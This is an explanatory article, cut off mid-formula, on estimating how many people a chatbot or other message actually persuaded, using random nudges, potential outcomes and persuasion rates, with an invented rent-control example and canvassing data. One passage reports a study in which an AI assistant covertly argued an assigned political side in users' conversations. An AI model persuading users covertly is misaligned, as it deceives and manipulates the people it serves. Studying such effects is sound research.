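# Estimating how many chatbot users were persuaded and how many would have changed their minds anyway

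## What it means to say that a chatbot changed someone's mind

Researchers who study AI persuasion measure how far talking to a chatbot, or reading a message that an AI system wrote, changes what people believe and how they act. A chatbot is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers typed questions in ordinary language. Experiments often report an average effect, such as how many points higher support for a policy is among people who talked to the chatbot. Researchers cannot tell from this average how many people the chatbot persuaded, or how many of those who ended up agreeing with it would have done so anyway. Economists and political scientists met the same problem earlier with television, newspapers and doorstep canvassing. One of their solutions was to nudge randomly chosen people towards a message and compare them with people who were not nudged. Among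 people whose exposure to the message depends on the nudge, researchers can then estimate, under stated assumptions, the share whom the message persuaded, the share who would have reached the same view anyway and the share who would not hold that view even after exposure. They still cannot identify which individuals the message persuaded.

Voters already ask chatbots for help deciding how to vote. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) described a West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, and cited a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots. Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026) reported that Californians had 14 ballot propositions (measures that voters accept or reject directly)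 to research.

California's Proposition 33, on the November 2024 ballot, would have let cities and counties extend rent control. It makes a good example because researchers tested a chatbot on it. Suppose an undecided voter asks a chatbot in mid-October what the measure would change and who opposes it, then votes yes in November. Her vote doesn't by itself show that the chatbot changed her mind, because she might have voted yes anyway.

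### Why the obvious comparisons fail

A voter who was undecided in October and voted yes in November after using a chatbot might have voted yes without it. Three weeks of a campaign also bring advertisements, the official voter guide and arguments with friends, and most people who mean to vote have to decide by election day. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 California voters that October and randomly gave each of them either a digital copy of the official guide or a chatbot that drew its answers from it. Among those given the guide instead of the chatbot who later reported how they had voted, 53% voted yes on Proposition 33 and 66% voted yes on a measure raising the minimum wage.

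In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) studied American towns whose cable companies added the conservative Fox News Channel between 1996 and 2000. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 3.5 percentage points across their sample over that period, but Fox News accounted for only 0.4 to 0.7 points in the towns that received it. Attributing the whole rise to the channel would have overstated its effect several times over.

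Comparing users with non-users is also difficult because people choose whether to ask a chatbot, and many already have a leaning when they do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who, when Claude declined to pick candidates for her, asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and work from their guides. Her ballot would have differed from the average Californian's whatever she had consulted. In DellaVigna and Kaplan's Fox News data, 37.5% of the channel's audience called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. They point out that this gap could exist because Republicans chose the channel or because watching it turned people into Republicans. They found a similar pattern in CNN's audience, which leaned the other way.

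The same sorting occurs among chatbot users. Ash and colleagues let participants return to their assigned source in the week after the first survey. Of those who returned to the chatbot, 67% were Democrats and 4% were Republicans, compared with 54% and 18% of those assigned the chatbot who did not return. The returners were also nearly five years older on average. A researcher can adjust for party and age because the survey asked about both, but not for curiosity or half-formed preferences that it did not measure.

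Randomising who is offered a chatbot does not prevent bias if the analyst then groups people by whether they used it. EGAP's methods guide *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* gives the example of 100 people assigned to a treatment, of whom only 80 take it. The 20 who decline are unlikely to be a random 20, so comparing the 80 with all the untreated people brings the bias back.

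### What she would have done otherwise

To say that the chatbot changed the voter's decision is to compare what she did after using it with what she would have done without it. Statisticians describe this comparison using potential outcomes. *Y*(1) is what a person would do with exposure, meaning that she uses the chatbot, and *Y*(0) is what she would do without it. Each equals 1 if she reaches the target outcome, here a yes vote, and 0 otherwise, including if she stays home. The chatbot made a difference to her if *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) differ. Because the voter used the chatbot, the election records contain her *Y*(1), but nobody can observe her *Y*(0).

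Both sides of the comparison have to be specified. People without the chatbot always do something else, which in *BallotBot* meant reading the official guide. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that one has to think about what the alternative is, since few voters would otherwise spend hours on research. Using the chatbot can also mean different things, because users shape the conversation. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a researcher assigning a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down and the troll escalates it, so they have very different conversations. Fresh and Shin argue that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to such a chatbot but, without further assumptions, not the effect of the conversation that the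 person helped to write. Exposure is therefore best understood as having used this chatbot, set up in this way, whatever it and the user went on to say.

With a yes-or-no outcome, a pair of potential outcomes can take four values, and each defines a response type:

- An *always type* votes yes with or without the chatbot.
- A *never type* does not vote yes in either case.
- A *mobilised type* votes yes only with the chatbot.
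- A *demobilised type* votes yes only without it, so that the message backfires.

The names come from research on voter turnout, where the target outcome is voting at all. When the target outcome is a yes vote, "mobilised" covers both people who switch from no to yes and people who would otherwise have stayed at home. The difference can matter. For example, DellaVigna and Kaplan concluded that Fox News worked at least partly by bringing more conservatives to the polls in Democratic-leaning districts.

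The voter in the example used the chatbot and voted yes, so she is either an always type or a mobilised type. The chatbot changed her vote only if she is a mobilised type, and no one can tell from her own record which type she is.

### Already holding the view, and coming round anyway

The always type includes everyone who would vote yes on Proposition 33 with or without the chatbot, whatever they thought beforehand. One such voter may have favoured rent control for years. Another may have had no opinion in October and would have decided to vote yes after reading the voter guide or talking to her sister. Only the second voter "would have changed her mind anyway", because the first already supported the measure.

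Researchers can address this by asking people for their view at the start and keeping only those who do not yet hold the view in question. Any always type left in the sample is then someone who would have changed their mind without the chatbot. The question has to come before the random nudge, so that the nudged and un-nudged people who remain still differ only by chance. If it comes later, the chatbot may already have influenced the answers. Ash and colleagues, who had other purposes, asked about voting intentions in their second survey, six days after participants had first used the chatbot or the guide, so their intention data could not be used for this.

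Restricting the sample to people who are undecided or opposed also makes the mobilised type correspond more closely to people who changed their minds. Some people who already support a measure would drift away during the campaign without the chatbot. They vote yes only if exposed to it, so they count as mobilised, although nobody would say they had changed their minds. Rafael Batista, who studies the behavioural effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might reinforce people's views this way by selecting material that persuades them further in the direction they already lean, leaving them more confident without having learned much. Excluding existing supporters makes it easier to count changed minds, but the sample can't then be used to study how chatbots affect those supporters.

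### Why an average is not enough

Suppose 1,000 voters all use a chatbot that argues for a measure. Without it, 500 of them would have voted yes; with it, 550 do. The average effect is 5 percentage points. Two very different electorates fit those figures:

| Response type | Electorate A | Electorate B |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 500 | 200 |
| Mobilised | 50 | 350 |
| Demobilised | 0 | 300 |
| Never | 450 | 150 |

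The chatbot changed 50 votes in electorate A, all in one direction, and 650 in electorate B, where most of the changes cancelled out. In each electorate, 550 people used the chatbot and voted yes. The chance that one of them, picked at random, voted yes because of the chatbot is 1 in 11 in A and 7 in 11 in B.

Even a flawless experiment that measured the two totals, 500 and 550, could not distinguish A from B. Assuming *monotone response*, meaning that there are no demobilised types, would single out A. This assumption is somewhat plausible for a chatbot that argues one side to everybody, but it has very little plausibility for CivicChats, a chatbot platform for ballot measures. University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes one of the platform's modes, which presents strong arguments against whatever position the user holds. If those arguments work, they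 turn some supporters into opponents and some opponents into supporters, so the average change may be near zero even though many votes change.

A finding of no average effect doesn't show that a chatbot changed nobody's mind, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Ash and colleagues estimated that *BallotBot* raised the yes vote by 1 point on the minimum-wage measure and by 9 points on each of the other two, with standard errors (the typical size of chance error) of 6 to 7 points. They interpreted these results as an imprecise null. Even if a much larger sample had shown average effects of zero, it might still have been unclear whether *BallotBot*, which lays out both sides, had changed nobody's vote or had changed equal numbers in each direction.

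### What a random nudge adds

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely make people use a chatbot or stop them from using one. But they can nudge a randomly chosen half of a sample with an invitation, a payment or a reminder. Such a nudge is called an instrument. EGAP sorts people into four compliance types by how they respond. *Compliers* use the chatbot only if they are nudged. *Always-takers* use it whether or not they are nudged, and *never-takers* don't use it in either case. *Defiers* use it only if they are not nudged, like someone who planned to try the chatbot but was put off by the invitation.

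Always-takers are people who always use the chatbot, and they are not necessarily always types, who always end up voting yes. Someone who always uses ChatGPT but always votes no is an always-taker and a never type.

Whether someone is a complier also depends on the nudge. EGAP notes, for example, that a phone call and a cash payment can lead different people to comply.

Four response types combined with four compliance types make sixteen possible groups. Yu (2024), in *A Binary IV Model for Persuasion*, assumes away the defiers and the demobilised, which leaves nine. In the terms of the ballot example they are:

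| Votes yes without chatbot | Votes yes with chatbot | Uses chatbot if not nudged | Uses chatbot if nudged | Response type | Compliance type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | Never | Never-taker |
| No | Yes | No | No | Mobilised | Never-taker |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Always | Never-taker |
| No | No | No | Yes | Never | Complier |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Mobilised | Complier |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Always | Complier |
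| No | No | Yes | Yes | Never | Always-taker |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mobilised | Always-taker |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always | Always-taker |

If the voter in such an experiment receives an invitation, uses the chatbot and votes yes, she could be a complier or an always-taker, and either an always type or a mobilised type, so four of the nine rows fit her. If she had used the chatbot without an invitation, two rows would fit. A few people fit only one row. Someone who receives an invitation, doesn't use the chatbot and votes yes must be a never-taker and an always type. But we can never tell from invitation, use and vote that a particular person is a mobilised type, or that they are a complier.

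Response types are easier to study in groups than in individuals. Never-takers don't use the chatbot and always-takers do, whether or not they are nudged, so the experiment can't compare either group with and without it. A never-taker may be mobilised, meaning that the chatbot would change their mind if they used it, but they never will. Compliers use the chatbot only if nudged, and chance decides who is nudged, so the experiment can compare compliers with and without it. The method uses this comparison to estimate the shares of the three response types among compliers.

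### From Fox News to chatbots

DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced to this literature the idea of counting the people persuaded instead of averaging over everybody. They found that Fox News raised a town's Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 points. This average effect was small partly because most residents did not watch the channel and some who did were already Republicans. DellaVigna and Kaplan scaled the effect up to allow for both facts and called the result a persuasion rate. They estimated that the channel had convinced between 3 and 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. The range was wide largely because the estimate depends on how one counts a viewer. In a survey, 17.3% of respondents recalled watching the channel in the past week, but audience diaries, which required a full half-hour of viewing, gave a far smaller figure. Other researchers later used the persuasion rate to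 compare campaigns, newspapers and broadcasters.

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2019) shows that this persuasion rate does not, in general, describe any particular group of people. The calculation divides an effect on compliers, the people who watch a channel because their cable company carries it, by the share of a wider population that was not already persuaded. If compliers differ from the rest of that population, the result can be impossible. The formula gave a rate of 110% when applied to data from an experiment with free subscriptions to *The Washington Post*.

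Jun and Lee proposed replacing the older measure with a proper conditional probability, P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *Y*(0) = 0). This is the fraction of people who take the action with the message, among those who would not take it without the message. It excludes what they call "preaching to the converted". The same rate computed only among compliers is the *local persuasion rate*. In the published version (Jun and Lee, 2023), they concluded that the older measure often overstates the causal rate.

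Jun and Lee's rate excludes everyone who would have acted anyway. Yu, a political scientist at Princeton, included them. He showed that, under the same assumptions, the data determine the shares of always, never and mobilised types among compliers. The data also determine the characteristics of each type, such as how many of the mobilised are Democrats, which a campaign would want to know before paying for more canvassing. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) has since extended the persuasion rate to settings where exposure jumps at a cut-off, and connects it to older work on the probability that one event caused another.

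These methods were developed to study canvassers, newspapers and television, and have only recently been applied to chatbots. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an AI assistant covertly argued an assigned side in some of its users' conversations. Assignment raised the share of participants who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. The researchers divided the difference in views between the assigned groups by that figure to estimate the effect on people who received the persuasion. They measured this effect as an average shift in views, in standard deviations. Yu's result on shares holds only for yes-or-no outcomes, so this average cannot be converted into a count of the people the assistant persuaded.

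## How a random nudge reveals the three shares

To estimate how many people a chatbot persuaded, researchers need a yes-or-no outcome, a random nudge and five assumptions. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and an invented experiment makes it easier to follow. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 California voters who are undecided about Proposition 33. They invite 1,000 of them, picked at random, to use a chatbot that argues for the measure. The other 1,000 get no invitation but can still find the chatbot themselves. After the election, everyone reports accurately whether they used it and how they voted. All the numbers are made up:

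| Group | Voted yes | Did not vote yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudged, used the chatbot | 270 | 330 | 600 |
| Nudged, did not use it | 180 | 220 | 400 |
| Not nudged, used the chatbot | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Not nudged, did not use it | 300 | 500 | 800 |

People who did not vote yes either voted no or did not vote on the measure. Everyone started undecided, so the always types are people who would have decided to vote yes anyway.

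### The five assumptions

Let *Z* stand for the nudge (1 for people who receive the invitation, 0 for the rest), *T* for exposure (1 for people who use the chatbot) and *Y* for the outcome (1 for a yes vote). *T*(1) is whether a person would use the chatbot if nudged, and *T*(0) is whether she would use it if not. Yu sets out the assumptions in this notation and takes them from Jun and Lee:

- *Random nudge*: *Z* is independent of *Y*(0), *Y*(1), *T*(0) and *T*(1). Chance alone decides who receives the invitation, so the two arms of the experiment contain the same mix of people, apart from sampling error.
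- *Exclusion restriction*: *Y*(*t*, *z*) = *Y*(*t*). For a person whose use of the chatbot is fixed, the invitation makes no further difference to her vote. An invitation that itself reminded people to vote would violate this.
- *First stage*: P(*T* = 1 | *Z* = 1) ≠ P(*T* = 1 | *Z* = 0). The invitation changes how many people use the chatbot.
- *No defiers*: *T*(1) ≥ *T*(0) for everyone. The invitation puts nobody off.
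- *Monotone response*: *Y*(1) ≥ *Y*(0) for everyone, where both are either 0 or 1. The chatbot turns nobody away from a yes vote.

Researchers can randomize the nudge themselves, and they can see the first stage in their data, where 60% of the nudged voters used the chatbot, compared with 20% of the others. The exclusion restriction, the absence of defiers and monotone response depend on what people would have done in other circumstances, so researchers have to argue for them.

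Persuasion research adds monotone response to the assumptions of the standard model of a random nudge, which the economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist published in 1994. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) points out that if exposure is treated as a nudge towards the outcome, mobilised people correspond to compliers and demobilised people to defiers. Monotone response therefore rules out defiers in the step from chatbot to vote, just as the no-defiers assumption rules them out in the step from invitation to chatbot.

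Monotone response is easier to defend for a one-sided message, and Jun and Lee make the case more exact with a small model of choice. In their model, a person acts if she thinks acting is likely enough to turn out well, and the likelihood she requires depends on how much she stands to gain. If a message never lowers anyone's estimate of that likelihood, everyone who would have acted without it will also act with it. Jun and Lee show that these two conditions are equivalent if people's possible gains vary widely enough. In the invented experiment, monotone response would fail if the chatbot argued so clumsily that some voters came away thinking rent control was less likely to help them.

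### From eight counts to three shares

If there are no defiers, everyone who ignores the invitation is a never-taker, so 400 of the 1,000 nudged voters are never-takers. Everyone who uses the chatbot without an invitation is an always-taker, so 200 of the 1,000 un-nudged voters are always-takers. Because the nudge is random, both arms contain about the same number of each type. The remaining 400 voters in each arm are compliers. Their share, 40%, is the difference in chatbot use between the arms, 60% minus 20%.

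The compliers are always mixed with another group. In the nudged arm they use the chatbot, so they are among the 600 users, along with the always-takers. In the un-nudged arm they don't use it, so they are among the 800 non-users, along with the never-takers. But the users in the un-nudged arm are all always-takers, and the non-users in the nudged arm are all never-takers, so researchers can subtract each group from the mixture in the other arm.

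Consider the always types. In the un-nudged arm, 300 non-users voted yes. Some were never-takers and some were compliers. In the nudged arm, the only non-users are never-takers, and 180 of them voted yes. By the exclusion restriction, never-takers vote the same way whether or not they receive the invitation that they ignore, so about 180 of the 300 yes votes in the un-nudged arm also came from never-takers. The other 120 came from compliers who voted yes without the chatbot. Monotone response implies that they would also have voted yes with it, so they are always types. They make up 120 of the 400 compliers, or 30%. In symbols:

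Always share = [P(*Y* = 1, *T* = 0 | *Z* = 0) − P(*Y* = 1, *T* = 0 | *Z* = 1)] ÷ [P(*T* = 1 | *Z* = 1) − P(*T* = 1 | *Z* = 0)]

The never types come from the users. In the nudged arm, 330 users did not vote yes, and these were always-takers and compliers. The 90 users who did not vote yes in the un-nudged arm were all always-takers. Subtracting them leaves 240 compliers who did not vote yes even with the chatbot. By monotone response they would not have voted yes without it either, so 60% of compliers are never types:

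Never share = [P(*Y* = 0, *T* = 1 | *Z* = 1) − P(*Y* = 0, *T* = 1 | *Z* = 0)] ÷ [P(*T* = 1 | *Z* = 1) − P(*T* = 1 | *Z* = 0)]

For the mobilised types, researchers need only the total vote in each arm. The nudged arm cast 450 yes votes and the un-nudged arm 410. The difference, 4 percentage points, is the assignment effect. The invitation changes chatbot use only among compliers, and the chatbot changes votes only among mobilised types, so the 40 extra votes came from mobilised compliers. They are 10% of all compliers:

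Mobilised share = [P(*Y* = 1 | *Z* = 1) − P(*Y* = 1 | *Z* = 0)] ÷ [P(*T* = 1 | *Z* = 1) − P(*T* = 1 | *Z* = 0)]

This is the assignment effect divided by the first stage. Economists call this ratio the local average treatment effect, or the complier effect. It is normally an average, but here, if nobody is demobilised, it is also a share of people, because *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) equals 1 for a mobilised person and 0 for everyone else. Yu credits a referee with this short proof.

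Without monotone response, the same subtractions would still show that 30% of compliers vote yes without the chatbot and 40% vote yes with it (270 minus 110 is 160, out of 400). But the 10-point rise would then be the share of compliers the chatbot moved to yes minus the share it moved away from yes.

The formulas make the three shares add up to 100% whatever the data, so that total doesn't confirm the assumptions. A negative share, however, would be a warning. For example, if the nudged arm had been larger and, after scaling to the same size, 350 of its never-takers had voted yes, subtracting them from 300 would have implied a negative number of always types.

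 Yu turns this idea into a formal test, which can refute the assumptions but can never verify them.

We can learn less from the counts about the other 600 voters in each arm. Of the 200 always-takers, the 90 who did not vote yes are never types, but the other 110 could be always types or mobilised types. Of the 400 never-takers, the 180 who voted yes are always types, but the other 220 could be never types or mobilised types.

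The method also depends on the outcome having only two values. Suppose the researchers ranked three outcomes: voting no, not voting and voting yes. Without the chatbot, one complier votes no and another stays at home. With it, one of the two stays at home and one votes yes. The chatbot may have moved each of them up one step, or it may have moved the first from no to yes and left the second at home. The totals are the same either way. Yu proves that with three outcomes the shares can't be determined, even if the chatbot never moves anyone down the ranking. They can be determined again if the outcomes are combined into "yes" and "anything else". Researchers can treat a rating scale the same way by choosing a cut-off, such as support above 50 out of 100, and counting the people the chatbot moves across it.

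### What a comparison of users and non-users would have found

Researchers who had only the un-nudged arm might have compared chatbot users with non-users. Of the 200 users, 55% voted yes, while 37.5% of the 800 non-users did. This 17.5-point gap is much larger than the chatbot's 10-point effect on compliers.

The gap partly reflects who the users are, since all of them are always-takers. In the nudged arm, where compliers also used the chatbot, 55% of always-takers and 40% of compliers voted yes. Exposure alone cannot explain this difference, because both groups used the same chatbot. The always-takers may have favored the measure more to begin with, or the chatbot may have persuaded more of them. We cannot separate these explanations with the data.

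In the nudged arm, the same comparison shows no gap, because 45% of both users and non-users voted yes. The invitation added compliers to the users, and they were less favourable to the measure than the always-takers. The remaining non-users were all never-takers, who were more favourable than the compliers. A researcher could therefore conclude that the chatbot was very persuasive or that it did nothing, depending on which arm she looked at.

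### The local persuasion rate

The 10% mobilised share counts persuaded people among all compliers. Jun and Lee's local persuasion rate leaves out the 30% who were going to vote yes anyway. In symbols, it is

P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *Y*(0) = 0, *T*(1) > *T*(0)),

where *T*(1) > *T*(0) picks out the compliers. To calculate it, researchers need the number of compliers who would not vote yes without the chatbot. In the un-nudged arm, 500 non-users did not vote yes, and the nudged arm shows that about 220 of these were never-takers. The other 280 were compliers. The chatbot mobilises 40 of them, so the local persuasion rate is 40 ÷ 280, or 14.3%. Jun and Lee's general formula is

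Local persuasion rate = [P(*Y* = 1 | *Z* = 1) − P(*Y* = 1 | *Z* = 0)] ÷ [P(*Y* = 0, *T* = 0 | *Z* = 0) − P(*Y* = 0, *T* = 0 | *Z* = 1)].

The distinction matters most when a view is already popular. If 60% of compliers had been always types, a chatbot that mobilised the same 10% would have persuaded a quarter of the 40% it could have persuaded.

Readers who want to know how many of a chatbot's apparent converts would have come round anyway need a different denominator again. In the nudged arm, 160 compliers used the chatbot and voted yes. Of these, 40 did so because of it and 120 would have voted yes regardless. Yu relates the local persuasion rate to this quantity, which the political scientist Teppei Yamamoto had studied earlier under the name of the complier causal attribution rate. The same 40 people therefore give three different percentages:

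| Question about compliers | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many does the chatbot persuade? | 40 of 400 | 10% |
| How many does it persuade among those who would not otherwise vote yes? | 40 of 280 | 14.3% |
| How many of those who use it and vote yes do so because of it? | 40 of 160 | 25% |

### DellaVigna and Kaplan's approximation

Most published persuasion rates come from an older formula. DellaVigna and Kaplan derived it for turnout experiments by supposing that a message convinces a fixed fraction *f* of the people who receive it and would not otherwise act. Let *t* be the share of people who would act without the message, and let *e* be the share who receive it in a given arm. The share who act in that arm is then *t* + *f*(1 − *t*)*e*. Subtracting one arm from the other and rearranging gives

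*f* = (assignment effect ÷ first stage) × 1 ÷ (1 − *t*).

If canvassers in an experiment visit nobody in the control group, turnout in that group is *t*. If some un-nudged people receive the message anyway, researchers can't observe *t*, so they use the control group's outcome as an approximation. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010) used persuasion rates of this kind to compare studies of subjects as different as advertising and analysts' recommendations.

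In the invented experiment, 41% of the un-nudged arm voted yes, so the approximation is 10% ÷ 59%, or 16.9%. This is higher than the local persuasion rate of 14.3% because the 59% is the share of the whole un-nudged arm that did not vote yes, not the share of compliers. Those 590 people were 280 compliers, 220 never-takers and 90 always-takers who had used the chatbot. Applying 59% to the 400 compliers implies that 236 of them were open to persuasion, when 280 were, so the approximation divides 40 by 236 instead of by 280.

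The 41% may overstate *t*, because the chatbot may have mobilised some of the 110 always-takers who used it and voted yes. Even the true *t* would not generally solve the problem, because it would describe the whole sample and not the compliers. Jun and Lee note that Fox News might be very persuasive among people who watch it only if their cable company carries it, but not at all persuasive once Democrats and independents who lean Democratic are included.

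The approximation equals the local persuasion rate only if the share of compliers who would not act without the message matches the share of the control group who do not act. Here those shares are 70% and 59%, so the approximation is too high. It would have been too low if compliers had been more favourable to the measure than the control group as a whole.

Yu's Proposition 4.1 gives the form this condition takes in two common designs. If only invited people can open the chatbot, there are no always-takers, and the two measures agree if and only if compliers and never-takers are equally likely to vote yes without it. Removing the 200 always-takers from each arm of the invented experiment lowers the approximation to 16%. This is still too high, because 45% of never-takers vote yes without the chatbot and only 30% of compliers do. If only 30% of never-takers had voted yes, both measures would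 have been 14.3%. Researchers can check this condition because they observe the never-takers' votes in the nudged arm.

In the other design, everyone who receives the invitation uses the chatbot, so there are no never-takers. The measures then agree if and only if the share of compliers who would not vote yes *without* the chatbot equals the share of always-takers who do not vote yes *with* it. In the invented data these shares are 70% and 45%, and they would probably match only by coincidence. When everyone does exactly what the nudge directs, the whole sample consists of compliers, so all of these differences disappear.

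### Why the records must belong to the same person

The calculations above use counts such as the 180 nudged voters who did not use the chatbot and voted yes. To get these counts, researchers have to know whether each person was nudged, used the chatbot and voted yes. Suppose they knew only the totals: 450 and 410 yes votes in the two arms, and 600 and 200 users. They could still divide 4 points by 40 points and conclude that the chatbot mobilised 10% of compliers, but they could not split the other 360 compliers into always types and never types.

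If all 360 were never types, the local persuasion rate would be 40 out of 400, or 10%. If all 360 were always types, only 40 people would have been open to persuasion and the chatbot would have persuaded all of them, a rate of 100%. Both cases fit the totals, and Jun and Lee prove that totals of this kind can never bring the upper limit below 100%. Without any information on exposure, the lower limit in the example falls from 10% to 6.8%, because everyone in the sample might then be a complier.

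This problem is common. DellaVigna and Kaplan took votes from town election returns and Fox News viewing from a separate audience survey, so they could not tell how any individual viewer had voted. Researchers who combined a chatbot company's usage logs with a county's published results would have the same problem. Experiments on turnout can avoid it because official US records show whether each registered person voted, though not for whom.

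Jun and Lee's results assume that researchers measure exposure correctly, so linking the records is not enough if people misreport it. If a random half of the users in each arm of the invented experiment had denied using the chatbot, the measured first stage would have been 20 points instead of 40. The assignment effect would still have been 4 points, so the apparent mobilised share would have doubled to 20%.

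### How precise the estimates are

So far the example has treated the counts as if chance had divided the voters perfectly evenly. In a real sample, the two arms would differ somewhat by luck. Every share above is one difference between the arms divided by another, and both differences are uncertain. Call them *N* and *D*, and their ratio *p*. The usual standard error is approximately

√[Var(*N*) − 2*p* Cov(*N*, *D*) + *p*² Var(*D*)] ÷ *D*.

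The covariance term is needed because *N* and *D* come from the same people. Statisticians call this approximation the delta method. DellaVigna and Kaplan use it, as do Jun and Lee. Standard software for instrumental-variable regression produces equivalent results. If researchers randomise separately within groups such as counties, they can calculate the local persuasion rate in each county and average the results. Jun and Lee weight this average by the number of compliers in each group rather than its total population, because the rate is meaningful only for compliers.

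The formula divides by the first stage, so the first stage must be clearly different from zero. Dividing by a number close to zero gives erratic results, and an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate may then contain the true value much less often than 95% of the time. Yu recommends using Anderson-Rubin intervals instead, which avoid the division. For each possible value of the share, *p*₀, the researcher tests whether *N* − *p*₀*D* differs from zero by more than chance would explain, and she keeps the values that the test does not reject.

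Take a candidate mobilised share of 25%. If it were correct, a first stage of 40 points should have produced an assignment effect of 10 points. The actual effect was 4 points. The shortfall of 6 points is about 2.7 times its standard error, so the test rejects 25%. A candidate of 15% implies an effect of 6 points, which is within the range of chance, so it stays in the interval. For the invented experiment, the two methods give:

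| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval, delta method | 95% interval, Anderson-Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 30% | 4.3 | 21.6% to 38.4% | 21.5% to 38.3% |
| Never share | 60% | 3.6 | 53.0% to 67.0% | 53.1% to 67.1% |
| Mobilised share | 10% | 5.5 | −0.8% to 20.8% | −0.8% to 20.9% |
| Local persuasion rate | 14.3% | 7.2 | 0.1% to 28.5% | −1.3% to 27.5% |

Even with 2,000 participants and a strong nudge, the results were consistent with the chatbot persuading nobody. Halving the standard errors would take about 8,000 participants.

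The last two rows also show a weakness of the delta method. The local persuasion rate is zero exactly when the mobilised share is zero, yet the delta method's interval excludes zero for one and includes it for the other. Anderson-Rubin intervals either both include zero or both exclude it, because testing a value of zero for either quantity is the same as testing whether the assignment effect is zero. Here both include it, since the effect is 4 points with a standard error of 2.2.

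The Anderson-Rubin interval widens when the nudge is weak, because the data then contain little information about the shares. If the invitation had raised chatbot use from 20% to only 23%, about 30 of the 1,000 people in each arm would have been compliers. A mobilised share of 10% would then have meant three extra yes votes, and with results like those the test would not have rejected any share between 0 and 100%.

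## What canvassing and newspaper experiments found

Researchers have done the full calculation for two experiments. In one, canvassers knocked on doors before local elections in six American cities. It covered almost 19,000 people and gives usable estimates of all three shares. In the other, households in Virginia received a free newspaper subscription before an election for governor. The data cover 701 people, the subscription was a weak nudge, and a single extra vote would have turned one of the estimated shares negative.

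### Canvassing in six cities

In 2001 the political scientists Donald Green, Alan Gerber and David Nickerson picked households at random from lists of registered voters in Bridgeport, Columbus, Detroit, Minneapolis, Raleigh and St. Paul. Canvassers tried to visit these households in the days before the election. They used a script that reminded people of the election and encouraged them to vote, without favouring a party, according to *Getting Out the Vote in Local Elections in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre at MIT. They reached between 14 and 45% of the households, depending on the city. Often nobody was home, the address was wrong or the resident sent them away.

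The nudge is being on the canvassers' list, exposure is hearing the script at the door, and the target outcome is voting in the local election. Yu reanalysed the records of 18,933 voters, 46% of whom were on the list. Canvassers spoke to 29.3% of the people on the list and practically nobody else. There were therefore practically no always-takers, and the first stage of 29.3 points is also the share of compliers, the people who open the door and listen if a canvasser comes.

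Yu's estimates, with 95% intervals, are:

| Among compliers | All six cities | Bridgeport only |
|---|---|---|
| Always types | 30.2% (26.1 to 34.3) | 11.1% (1.9 to 20.2) |
| Mobilised types | 7.9% (3.5 to 12.3) | 13.9% (3.3 to 24.5) |
| Never types | 61.9% (60.2 to 63.6) | 75.0% (69.7 to 80.3) |
| Local persuasion rate | 11.3% (5.6 to 17.1) | 15.7% (5.1 to 26.2) |

Anderson-Rubin intervals are almost identical, as expected with a strong nudge and a large sample. The interval for never types is much narrower than the others because researchers can observe this share almost directly. With no always-takers, everyone who spoke to a canvasser was a complier, and 61.9% of them did not vote. To estimate the always types, researchers have to take the voters in the comparison group and subtract those whom canvassers would have missed, which adds error.

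The other 38.1% of the people who spoke to a canvasser did vote. Mobilised types make up 7.9 of those 38.1 points, so about one in five of these voters voted because of the visit, and the rest would have voted anyway. A campaign that counted every canvassed voter as a success would have overstated its effect almost fivefold. Yu estimates that there were 438 mobilised compliers in the full sample, but this includes people in the comparison group, whom nobody visited. The visits produced roughly 200 extra votes.

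In a table that Jun and Lee compiled from earlier work, the older formula gives 11.5% on these data, close to the local persuasion rate of 11.3%. The two differ little because similar shares of compliers and never-takers, about 30% and 28%, would have voted without a visit.

The effect of canvassing varied widely between places, which the pooled figures don't show. J-PAL reports that being on the list to be canvassed raised turnout by 4.0 points in Bridgeport, where only 9.9% of the comparison group voted, while canvassing in Raleigh had no significant effect. Across the six sites, the average effect was 2.1 points, or 7.1 points among people who could be reached, slightly below Yu's pooled estimate of 7.9 points. All of these elections were local. According to VoteAmerica's *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, such effects are weaker in midterm and presidential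 elections, when people already hear a great deal about the vote. Yu's estimate is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the same visit in a presidential year.

Monotone response is fairly plausible for a polite reminder to vote, and Yu's test did not reject the assumptions. But a visit could irritate someone into staying at home, and the next section considers how the shares change if some people do react that way.

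### Describing people nobody can identify

Researchers can estimate what the mobilised types were like on average, using the same subtraction that gave their share, even though no record shows which of the canvassed voters they were.

In the invented experiment on rent control, 450 of the 1,000 nudged people voted yes and 410 of the 1,000 others did. The extra 40 were mobilised compliers. Suppose that 230 of the 450 were Democrats, and 200 of the 410. The nudged arm then has 30 extra Democratic yes voters among its 40 extra yes voters, so 75% of the mobilised compliers are Democrats. Everyone else who votes yes does so in both arms, and because chance made the arms alike, these people and their party loyalties cancel out. For a characteristic *X*, such as being a Democrat, the formula is

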